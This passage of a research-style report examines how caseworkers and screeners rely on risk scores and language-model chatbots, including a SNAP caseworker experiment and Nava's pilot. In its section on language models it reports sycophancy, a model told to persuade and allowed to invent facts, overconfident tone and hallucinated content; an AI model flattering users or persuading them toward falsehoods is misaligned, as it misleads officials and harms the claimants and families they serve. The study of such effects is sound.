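| Very high | +1.6 | +3.0 | −1.6 | −1.7 |

The "score available" columns are the better guide, because teams chose when to use the score and may have chosen unusual cases. In those columns, teams with access seem to have sent on slightly fewer low-risk cases and slightly more high-risk ones. The contrast between the "high" and "very low" bands is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but the regressions give no margin of error for most individual figures. Informal assessments became less common in every band.

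The score also came with a colour, from green for very low risk to red for very high. Haim and Vaithianathan compared cases just above and just below each of the four boundaries between colours. Most boundaries made no difference. Investigations were more common just above the boundary between orange and red, but less common just above the one between very low and low risk, which makes little sense as a response to a warning. With two outcomes at four boundaries, one or two odd results could easily be chance. The effect was weak compared with Kentucky's bail reform, where judges responded to a change in the recommendation. Teams that see only a colour have no recommended action to follow and nobody to share the blame with.

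Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score's effects came mostly in the first months and then faded, even though teams consulted it more and more often. Their regression tables do not break the results down by month, so this finding is less secure than the others. They suggest that teams either lost interest in the score or learned from it. If teams learned from it, they may have started to judge afternoon cases in the same way, which would shrink the difference between morning and afternoon even as the tool's influence grew. The score may also have become less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the pandemic. An agency would need to know which of these had happened, because retraining the model would not help a team that had stopped paying attention to the score.

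The Colorado trial does not settle whether the effects last. The reduction in harm was similar for children who entered in the first three quarters of the trial, but there was no reduction for those who entered in the last quarter. However, the hospital records ended three months after the trial did, so this last group had little time to show a benefit. Every team also gained access to the score once the trial was over.

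The western county's score may have helped even though investigation rates changed little. In the Colorado trial, investigation rates did not change either, and the benefit appeared only in hospital records, which Haim and Vaithianathan did not have. They did look at whether someone reported the child again within two years, but they compared cases where teams had used the score with cases where they had not. Repeat reports were 3 percentage points less common when teams used the score in one of their tables, and 5 points more common in another.

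Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate high-risk cases unless the team gives reasons not to. Part of their argument is that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. That comparison is unfair to the teams, who were applying a legal standard, not predicting removals. The Colorado estimates also suggest that such a rule may add little when teams already consider the score.

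### Doubts about the measures and the researchers

Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of maltreatment. Most injuries are accidents, and many neglected children never see a doctor. Neglect featured in about three quarters of the Colorado referrals, and Grimon and Mills tried to capture it by counting emergency visits that better care could have prevented and visits linked to drugs or alcohol. Visits that doctors recorded as maltreatment fell by 16%, but they were so rare that we can learn almost nothing from the drop. Families might also have avoided hospitals after contact with the agency, but the total number of visits hardly changed, and the visits that fell were the kinds most closely associated with maltreatment.

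Because assignment was random, accidents unrelated to maltreatment should be equally common in both groups. They make an effect harder to detect but should not create a false one.

Repeat reports are a weaker measure because they depend on who happens to see the child and decides to call. Similar doubts led the Allegheny County Department of Human Services to drop repeat reports from its own score. In the Colorado trial, they fell by only about 5%, which could easily be chance. Reports from the police, which investigators confirm more often, fell by 12.5%, and reports from teachers and other school staff rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. If Grimon and Mills had relied on repeat reports, they would have found no clear benefit. The fall in reports in Northampton would be more convincing if hospital records supported it.

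Foster placements have a different weakness, since the agency's own decisions help produce them. If supervisors place more high-scoring children in care because of the scores, a score that predicts placement will look more accurate, whether or not those children were in danger.

Some of the researchers also have an interest in the results. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon teams, developed the Colorado tool with colleagues at a university research centre. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, but the centre ran the random assignment for their trial and made mistakes. It overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers then left out. Another 80 children moved from the group without a score to the group with one. If those 80 had suffered no hospital harm, the estimated benefit would fall from 0.050 to 0.041 standard deviations and would no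 longer be significant (p = 0.10).

Nothing suggests that these errors were deliberate. Grimon and Mills registered their main outcomes in advance and used hospital records that the developers did not control. The study that Vaithianathan co-wrote also reports the least impressive effects of the three, which would be unexpected from a developer trying to promote a tool. The more serious problem is that only one trial has linked a screening score to children's health, and its main result is close to the threshold of significance. Another county could repeat the trial with the same hospital measures, decide in advance how to combine them, and have a group unconnected with the developers run the random assignment.

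## How advice from a language model differs from a score

The evidence so far concerns numbers, labels and yes-or-no recommendations. An agency about to give its caseworkers a chatbot might still hope to learn from it, since the officials and their workloads are the same. For the findings to carry over, a language model would have to resemble a score in six ways:

1. It gives one answer, which the official accepts or rejects as a whole.
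2. The official has evidence about the case that did not come from the tool.
3. The tool gives no reasons, so it can't talk anyone into a mistake.
4. The answer depends on the case, not on who asks or how.
5. The tool errs at a fairly steady rate, which people can learn.
6. Records show when an official departed from the advice.

All six premises are roughly true of Allegheny County's score, but each can fail for a language model. If all six held for both, officials would probably rely on the two in similar ways, and agencies could check whether they did. How badly a premise fails depends on how the model is used. A model that returned only "eligible" or "not eligible" would be close to a score.

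### One reply, several claims

Suppose a caseworker asks a language model what happens to a claimant's rent support now that her adult son has moved back in. The reply contains four claims: the son counts as part of the household, his earnings affect the award, the claimant must report the change, and she has three months to do it. The first three are right, but the actual deadline is one month.

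A caseworker who recognises three correct claims in a model's reply has some reason to believe the fourth, which makes overreliance more likely. If she notices that the reply gives the wrong deadline, she may underrely on it by rejecting all of it, including a correct rule about earnings that she did not know. Selective adherence also becomes easier, because she can keep the sentences that fit her view of the claimant and ignore the rest, whereas going against a score means rejecting it.

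Small errors are harder to catch than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors that researchers planted. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. A wrong deadline is a small error in a paragraph of advice, but it may cause a claimant to lose her rent support.

### Facts instead of a verdict

A screener reads a model's summary of a family's ten-year file. The summary says that a violent father has left the home but omits last month's note that he is back. The screener closes the report. She made her own judgment, but she relied on the model's incomplete account of the facts. This differs from accepting bad advice in the usual sense, because the model recommended nothing.

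Allegheny's screeners coped with wrong scores partly because they had heard the call and could open the records. A language model's summary tends to replace that evidence, so we should expect more overreliance, especially errors of omission, where officials miss something because the summary left it out. Asking a screener for her own judgment first would not reveal this overreliance if she had already read the summary. Officials who rely too little on the summary would reread the whole file, and the tool would save them no time. Selective adherence could show up in what officials check, if one who distrusts a family verifies the reassuring statements and accepts the damaging ones unchecked.

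In the largest experiment on checking machine-supplied facts, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a sentence that gave a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the sentences themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models make. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors they could spot only by applying a rule from the instructions, although the rules were on the same screen.

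Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They let more wrong figures stand, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence of automation bias. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). The extra work made people reluctant to reject any figure, which is a problem only if accepting a wrong figure does more harm than rejecting a correct one. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

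Other results are mixed. Hammar and Jansson (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, describe an experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams checked published social science findings. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant detected fewer major errors than teams without it, according to Brodeur, the corresponding author. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court cases with AI findings that cited the documents. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they worked 24% to 34% faster.

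Citations probably explain some of that success, but a citation can't point to something the model left out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were deletions. A person who reads only the summary is no better placed than those systems to notice a missing note.

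### Reasons that persuade

An adjudicator rightly believes that a hospital stay excuses a claimant's missed appointment. She asks a language model to confirm this, and it responds with three tidy paragraphs arguing that the claimant had to give notice in advance, though no such rule exists. A score could also have pointed to the wrong decision, but without an argument to persuade her.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two kinds of advice directly. In one of its experiments, 420 psychology students answered reasoning questions and then got advice on five of them. Some saw only a line that gave "the correct answer", and others chatted with a language model for up to five minutes. The last question was always one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the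 advice was always wrong. Students changed 17% of answers after seeing the line and 42% after the conversation.

The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. An agency's assistant isn't given those instructions, so 42% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary use. Still, the gap between 17% and 42% suggests that findings about bare recommendations underestimate how much a chatbot can sway people.

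A language model gives reasons for its advice, and because good reasons persuade people as well as bad ones, this may reduce underreliance while increasing overreliance. It matters whether people can tell good reasons from bad ones, and that seems to depend on what they already know. When Jones and colleagues chose questions on which students were confident, the model's first attempt to change their minds succeeded 84% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 57% if it was not. When students were unsure, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Officials mostly consult chatbots about rules they don't know well, where they are least able to judge the reasoning. Reasons could also increase selective adherence by giving officials a respectable justification for decisions they already favoured, though none of these experiments tested that.

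Tone adds to the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that models tend to sound confident whether or not they are right, and that people mistake polished answers for reliable ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that people rely less on answers in which the model expresses uncertainty in the first person. But a phrase like "I'm not sure" helps only if it appears more often when the answer is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person test of three remedies, including a standing disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words. All three reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally failed to make people's reliance more appropriate, presumably because people also rejected more good advice. In another experiment the paper describes, explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources were associated with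 less overreliance.

### Answers that depend on the question

Allegheny's tool would give two screeners with the same file the same number, but a language model's answer may depend on how each screener words the question. It may list concerns for a screener who types "Is there enough here to investigate?" and reassurances for one who types "Can I close this one?" Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking.

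Sycophancy would probably make selective adherence worse. An official who is suspicious of a claimant because of the claimant's surname would ask a question that reflects the suspicion, get arguments that support it, and mistake them for independent confirmation. Overreliance would rise and be hard to detect, because the official and the tool would agree.

The best test so far had a more reassuring result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people choices drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot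 ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse.

People seem to have learned something from the slanted advice and discounted some of the slant. A more sycophantic version, with a gap of 59 points, weakened the effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that their standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as average.

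In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people talked to a model that treated their conduct as either justified or unjustified. Those told they were justified were less willing to repair a conflict. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used a chatbot while trying to discover a hidden rule. Conlon and Schwardmann take it as evidence that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports an existing belief. Searching for a hidden rule resembles investigating fraud more closely than choosing investments does.

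None of these experiments varied the name or background of the person being judged, so the prediction about selective adherence remains untested. An agency should not yet assume that a chatbot will make biased officials more biased. Wording is still a problem even if officials discount flattery, because two families with the same history could be treated differently depending on what someone typed.

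### No error rate to learn

A caseworker might ask a model about wages for three months and get correct answers, then ask about a claimant who owns a share of a family farm and get a wrong one. The correct answers about wages would have given her almost no evidence of how reliable the model was on questions about farms.

A county can work out what share of children with a score of 15 later entered care and show it on the screen. A language model has no single figure like that, because its accuracy varies with the subject, the wording and the version in use. Bengio and colleagues call the capabilities of current systems "jagged", meaning they do some hard tasks well and fail at some easy ones. Systems can also differ widely on the same task, as in Litvak's test, where the best caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently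 than ever* (2026) describes invented quotations that a book's author and a journalist failed to catch.

People can learn how good an adviser is only if they find out when it was wrong. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students learned the right answer after each conversation. Of these students, 67% then gave up a correct answer after talking with a model that had been right four times, compared with 21% for a model that had been wrong four times. Among students who got no feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, Beck and colleagues found that whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference to how well people checked the next seven. A caseworker usually hears about a wrong answer only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later.

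When people don't know a language model's error rate, they judge it by their impressions. After it succeeds on easy questions, they may rely on it too much for hard ones. They may also rely on it too little, since earlier research cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people judge a model to be less accurate when it fails at something easy.

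Impressions may also lead officials to miss some kinds of mistake more than others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's answers, already marked right or wrong, with a plainly mistaken grade of 5 out of 10. When the pupil deserved an 8, teachers' own grades were further from the fair one if they were told the 5 came from an AI rather than a colleague. The average distance was 1.59 points instead of 1.39, or 14% more (22% more in the researchers' regression). When the pupil deserved a 2, the label made no detectable difference. If officials react similarly, they would let an AI's overly strict reading of a benefit rule stand more often than a colleague's. If the model is stricter about the kinds of case some groups tend to have, this could hurt those groups more than others, even if no official holds a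 stereotype.

The teachers' result carries some weight because they were professionals doing a familiar job. Many studies of automation bias use online workers with no stake in the task, and *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none, when experts did work like their own. The Dutch civil servants were less willing to follow an algorithm than to follow a human expert, which is another reason not to generalise from the teachers to every office.

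### When errors become rare

Models are getting better, which should reduce mistakes but also changes the reviewer's job, because errors come up less often. An official who checks 100 replies a week comes across about two errors a day if 10% of the replies contain one. If 1% do, she comes across one a week on average, and none in more than a third of weeks (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

The number of errors that get through equals the number the model makes times the share the reviewer misses. The shares of errors she catches in this table are invented to show what happens if her attention slips as errors become rarer.

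| Replies with an error | Errors per week | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 5% | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In this example, halving the AI's error rate from 10% to 5% makes the final result slightly worse, because the share of errors that the reviewer misses rises from 20% to 50%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) derives the same possibility from a mathematical model, in which it arises when people overrate the AI. At a 1% error rate the public is better off than at 10%, and would be even if the reviewer caught nothing. But the reviewer now catches only 30% of the AI's errors, down from 80% at the 10% rate, so having a human check every reply gives much less protection to a claimant whose answer is wrong.

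Detection is likely to fall, partly because people miss more of what they seldom see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and they missed a smaller share as cancerous cells became more common. Taking a majority vote of seven judgments did not help at 10%, because most people made the same mistake. A second reader may therefore add less protection than an agency expects.

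Checking drafts takes more time than it saves when errors are rare. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 / 600). At a 10% error rate, each check prevents the loss of an hour on average. At 1% it prevents the loss of only six minutes, and by this arithmetic a reviewer can sensibly skip it. In a benefit office, however, the official spends the 27 minutes, while the claimant bears much of the harm from a missed error.

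As the AI makes fewer errors, managers will also find it harder to notice when a reviewer has stopped checking. If 10% of 100 replies in a week contain errors, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors ends with 98 correct replies, and one who checks nothing ends with 90. If the error rate is 1%, they end with 99.8 and 99. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the AI improves.

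It is uncertain whether officials who check text will become less careful. The students who sorted cells knew in advance how many were cancerous. The people in the experiments by Beck's and Jones's teams had to work out how reliable the AI was, and mostly did not adjust. How carefully people check may therefore depend more on the error rate they believe than on the true one. *Counting the Bandages* offers a hint of this, although its reviewer was an AI. The reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per draft when researchers told it that 3% of drafts had errors and the true rate was 30%. An agency that announces its assistant is "99% accurate" could reduce checking on all cases, including the unusual ones where the assistant is wrong far more often.

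Rarer errors also make an override more likely to reject correct advice. If 1% of replies are wrong and an official rejects 5%, at least four in five of her rejections are mistakes. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right 75% of the time, about two thirds of people's overrides already rejected correct advice. Better models also may not lead to better work by the people who use them. In a trial with over 500 professionals, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found that newer models produced better work on their own, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed the same.

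### No record of an override

Overrides are harder to identify when the advice comes from a language model than when it is a score. Suppose two caseworkers ask a model whether a claimant can backdate a claim, and the model tells both that he can't. One disagrees and approves the backdating, while the other accepts the answer and refuses. The agency may have logged both conversations, but nothing marks the first as an override. Researchers could study Allegheny's faulty scores because the county had stored the score shown on screen with the decision. A chat log contains a question and a written reply, often without a case number to link them to a decision.

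Researchers have started to look for other signs that people rely too much on a chatbot. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that planted false information in a chatbot's replies and tracked users' mouse and keyboard activity. People who avoided the false information tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently once they had verified a reply. Those who accepted it kept going back to the chatbot's text. Some of them had hesitated and asked follow-up questions before accepting it, so a manager who took follow-up questions as a sign of careful checking would be misled.

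The missing record probably affects officials' behaviour as well as research. An official can ignore a chatbot without a supervisor's approval and copy a wrong answer without anyone seeing, so both underreliance and overreliance are easy. Axios reports a March 2026 study of service workers in which the main reason for not checking AI-written content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Selective adherence would be the hardest to detect. If caseworkers ignored favourable replies about some groups of claimants, the agency would see only that those groups received fewer approvals. It could not tell whether the model, the wording of the questions or the staff were responsible.

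## Chatbot answers to questions about benefit rules

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment that avoids the gaps in agencies' chat logs. They prepared a chatbot's answers in advance, so they knew which were right, and recorded how 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles responded.

The questions concerned the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. States have a new reason to want help with its rules, because a 2025 law will eventually require most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% to pay part of the cost of benefits. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

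In May 2026 the nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced SNAP Policy Navigator, a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about benefit rules (Route Fifty, *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI*, 2026). The chatbot cites its sources, and the caseworker makes the decision.

### How the experiment worked

The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average and came from more than 30 nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. They do not decide claims. They may deal with a dozen or more programmes, so few can become experts in any one.

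To write realistic questions, the researchers started from federal data on the mistakes that state agencies make in SNAP cases. They had a language model draft questions about those mistakes, and at least two SNAP auditors verified each answer. One question asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A card above the question gives the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability and employment. The answer is yes only if the client is over 60 or legally disabled.

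Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions. Thirty-one, chosen at random, worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The suggestions came from two OpenAI models, and SNAP experts helped choose the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one. Each suggestion appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it.

The researchers set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot by choosing which version to show. They used ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%.

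### How much the suggestions helped

Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20–25% expected from guessing. The table groups the ten levels into three bands, as the researchers did. The average chatbot accuracy in each band is calculated from the number of people at each level.

| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gain over no suggestions |
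|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% | – |
| 53–73% right | 26 | 63% | 57% | 8 points |
| 80–93% right | 17 | 87% | 73% | 24 points |
| 96–100% right | 51 | 98% | 76% | 27 points |

The suggestions therefore helped caseworkers on average in every band, but even with them the caseworkers did worse than the chatbot. This is augmentation without complementarity, in the terms used for risk scores.

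Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the suggestions and 38 seconds without them, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of several seconds in either direction. They also reported slightly less mental effort with the suggestions, though this difference could be due to chance.

Afterwards, caseworkers estimated what share of the chatbot's suggestions had been right. Their estimates averaged 76% but were almost unrelated to the chatbot's actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers do not seem to have been told the right answers during the test, which may explain the weak correlation. The students who got no feedback from Jones's team did not adjust to the chatbot's quality either.

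The experiment was also a limited test of selective adherence. For 38 of the 45 questions, the researchers varied the client's age or gender without changing the right answer. This made no significant difference to accuracy, with or without suggestions. But the researchers did not vary names or ethnicity, and stereotypes may have little influence on a multiple-choice question about deductions.

### When a chatbot does more harm than good

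Averages don't show how much harm wrong suggestions do, so Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. These questions were harder than the rest, and caseworkers without suggestions got only 38% of them right. Accuracy rose to 72.9% with a correct suggestion and fell to 18.5% with a wrong one.

The formula for aided accuracy, a × p + (1 − a) × q, turns these figures into a break-even point. Here a is the chatbot's accuracy, p is 72.9% and q is 18.5%. The chatbot stops doing harm when aided accuracy equals the 38% that caseworkers achieve alone:

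a = (38 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5) = 0.36

A chatbot that is right more than 36% of the time would therefore improve the average answer to these questions. The same calculation gives very different thresholds for easy and hard questions, which the researchers defined by how well caseworkers answered them without suggestions.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
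|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On easy questions, a right suggestion raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 45, so it takes more than four right suggestions to make up for one wrong one. On hard questions, a right suggestion raises accuracy by 45 points and a wrong one lowers it by only 9, because most people would have got the question wrong anyway.

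The calculation assumes that p and q do not change with the chatbot's overall accuracy, and the data support this. Once the researchers accounted for each question's difficulty and whether the chatbot's suggestion was right, the chatbot's overall accuracy made no detectable difference to caseworkers' answers.

The 36% figure applies only to the 35 questions. For the whole test, the researchers also fitted a straight line:

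caseworkers' accuracy = 21.7 + 0.565 × chatbot's accuracy (both in %)

This line reaches the unaided score of 49% when the chatbot is right about 48% of the time. The 48% figure is an extrapolation, because it is slightly below the accuracy of the worst chatbot in the experiment.

The figure for easy questions is much less certain because it comes from only four questions. The gain from right suggestions on those questions was not statistically significant, though the large loss from wrong suggestions is better established. If the true gain were zero, no chatbot could improve on what caseworkers already knew. If the gain were at the top of its plausible range, the break-even point would be about 66%.

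### What this means for deployment

A chatbot from the company Nava inspired the experiment. It got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, but 76% when the researchers asked them without answer options, as a caseworker would.

Suppose a chatbot is right 76% of the time on every kind of question. By the formula, caseworkers' accuracy would rise from 22% to 55% on the hard questions but fall from 75% to 72% on the easy ones. An agency that looked only at the average would see a large improvement and miss the new errors on easy questions.

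Real chatbots are probably more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones. The researchers had a usable wrong suggestion for 20 of the 30 hard questions but only four of the 31 easy ones. Still, an agency should test a chatbot separately on questions that its staff already answer well, because wrong suggestions could lower their accuracy most on those questions.

State eligibility workers have more training in SNAP than nonprofit caseworkers, so they would find more of the questions easy. They would probably gain less from the same chatbot and need a more accurate one to avoid harm. The 27-point gain is therefore a poor forecast of how much such a tool would help eligibility workers.

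How much a chatbot helps also depends on when caseworkers see its advice. If they consult it only when they are stuck, most of their questions will be hard, and even a mediocre chatbot will help. A chatbot that comments on every case also gives advice on questions they would have answered correctly without it.

An average also counts every error equally, even though a mistake about a small deduction costs a family less than a mistake that leads them to believe they can't get SNAP at all. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps should not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility.

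Questions whose answers depend on the client's circumstances also need care. Each test had four such questions, including the one about medical travel. Caseworkers answered about 33% of them correctly on their own, but only 7% after seeing a wrong suggestion. A general rule can sound convincing even when it does not apply to the client on the card.

### A plateau or a straight line

The researchers found that caseworkers' accuracy began to level off when the chatbot was about 80% accurate. They call this the "AI underreliance plateau", meaning that people consistently do worse than the AI helping them. The gap was largest on hard questions, where caseworkers answered only 65% correctly even with a chatbot that was always right.

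The gap between the chatbot's accuracy and the caseworkers' is real, but it can grow as the chatbot improves without the caseworkers' accuracy levelling off. If p and q stay the same, the accuracy formula gives a straight line with a slope of p − q. For the 35 questions that slope is 0.54, close to the 0.565 of the line for the whole test. Each extra point of chatbot accuracy then adds only a little over half a point to the caseworkers' accuracy, so they fall further behind.

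A true plateau would mean that the slope falls at high chatbot accuracy. There is a hint of this between the middle and top bands, where the chatbot's average accuracy rose by 11 points and the caseworkers' by only 3, rather than the 6 or so that the line predicts. Among caseworkers who passed an attention check, accuracy barely rose, from 76.1% to 76.6%. But the middle band contained only 17 people, and the 3-point shortfall is well within the margin of error. The straight line also explains slightly more of the variation between caseworkers (45%) than separate averages for the three bands do (43%).

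The experiment's results therefore fit either a plateau or a straight line, and the difference matters to an agency deciding whether to pay for a better model. Raising the chatbot's accuracy from 85% to 95% would raise caseworkers' accuracy from about 70% to 75% if the relationship is a straight line, but would barely change it if there is a plateau.

### Whether distrust explains the gap

Gosciak and colleagues believe the gap comes from a lack of trust, and they have some evidence. Caseworkers who thought more of the suggestions were right scored higher, by about 0.27 points for each point of perceived accuracy, even among those who had seen equally good chatbots. Trusting caseworkers may have scored higher because they followed more suggestions. But caseworkers who already knew the rules may also have rated the chatbot highly because it agreed with them.

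Other results suggest that participants did not generally distrust the chatbot. Only about 10% had a negative view of chatbots, and three quarters of those who saw the suggestions called them very or extremely helpful. They reported using about 70% of the suggestions. How often their answers matched the suggestions depended mostly on the person and did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Those who had followed more suggestions earlier in the test were more likely to follow the next one.

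Wrong suggestions also misled caseworkers, although distrust should have protected them. On the 35 questions, right suggestions eliminated about 56% of the errors caseworkers would otherwise have made, and wrong suggestions eliminated about 51% of the right answers they would otherwise have given. These figures compare groups, because nobody recorded caseworkers' answers before they saw a suggestion, but they suggest that caseworkers gave right and wrong suggestions similar weight.

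A simpler explanation is that caseworkers followed most suggestions regardless of the chatbot's accuracy and could not tell which ones to reject. This habit looks like underreliance when the chatbot is nearly perfect and like overreliance when it is often wrong. Someone who believes three quarters of the suggestions are right may think it prudent to reject about a quarter of them, but if they can't tell which ones are wrong, most of the suggestions they reject will be right.

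The researchers are right that caseworkers in this test made more errors by not using correct suggestions than by following wrong ones. If a chatbot were right on 85 of 100 questions like the 35 in the test, caseworkers would get about 23 wrong despite a correct suggestion. Wrong suggestions would lead them to miss only about three that they would otherwise have got right. If they copied every suggestion, they would get only 15 wrong.

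Copying the chatbot's answers works here because the caseworkers knew so little about these questions. It would also leave clients with no protection against the chatbot's errors. If the problem is that staff can't tell good advice from bad, encouraging them to trust the chatbot would lead them to follow more of both. Helping them check individual answers could make them less likely to accept bad advice or reject good advice. The researchers propose citations for this purpose, but the chatbot's suggestions in the experiment had none.

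Caseworkers did not follow wrong suggestions noticeably more often when the chatbot made few of them. This only mildly eases the worry that people check less carefully as errors become rarer, because caseworkers caught few errors whatever the chatbot's error rate, and the test lasted one sitting rather than months of routine work.

### How far the results apply to real work

The test probably exaggerates the benefit of a chatbot. Multiple-choice questions prevent vague or irrelevant replies, which is partly why Nava's chatbot did worse without answer options. Nobody had to write a prompt, and experts had picked the most helpful version of each right answer.

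The comparison group was also at a disadvantage because the researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools. About 45% of them use Google more than once a day in their usual work. A caseworker who can search for the rule would presumably get more than 49% right, so the gain over ordinary practice is likely to be smaller than the gain in the experiment. The time comparison may also differ from ordinary practice, but it is unclear in which direction. A chatbot could save caseworkers a search through a policy manual, but typing and rephrasing questions would take time that the experiment left out.

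The wrong suggestions may have done more damage than a real chatbot's mistakes would, because experts chose the most plausible wrong answers to suggest. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and participants said that, on average, about half of the questions resembled situations from their daily work.

About 37% of participants failed the attention check, which told them to choose an answer they would not normally pick. The researchers kept these people in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. Without them, the average gain was still 21 points, and the correlation between perceived and actual accuracy rose only to 0.13. Inattention, at least as this check measured it, therefore does not explain why participants left so much good advice unused.

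A more serious limit is that each level from 53% to 93% had only five to eight caseworkers, compared with 15 to 19 at each level from 96% up. The results for the three bands are fairly reliable, but the claim that accuracy starts to flatten at 80% depends on very few people.

### Nava's pilot

Participants in the experiment automatically saw a suggestion for every question, but staff in an office first have to open the chatbot. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Some of the researchers work for Nava, and the academics who ran the experiment with them also co-wrote this evaluation.

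Unlike the chatbot in the experiment, the real one drew on sources that Nava had vetted, cited them, and was supposed to indicate when it could not answer a question. About 65% of the caseworkers used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each over the 14 weeks, and use declined over that time. Use was higher at sites that dealt with clients quickly than at those that worked with them over a long period, and the heaviest users were at sites where managers and colleagues encouraged it.

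When asked whether they would recommend the chatbot to colleagues, 40% of respondents were enthusiastic and about 29% were clearly unenthusiastic. The second figure is inferred from the overall score of 11, which is the difference between the two percentages.

Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives five reasons why caseworkers rarely used the chatbot or stopped using it. Some needed it only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, or preferred to check official websites. The chatbot also lacked local information, such as nearby shelters, and some caseworkers feared that its rules were out of date.

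Only the fear of outdated rules is clearly about trust. Much of the underreliance in the pilot therefore happened before anyone had seen an answer, and more convincing answers would do little to reduce it. Some of the low use may have been sensible. A caseworker who skips the chatbot because she already knows the rule avoids asking it easy questions, where a wrong answer does the most damage, provided she is right about the rule.

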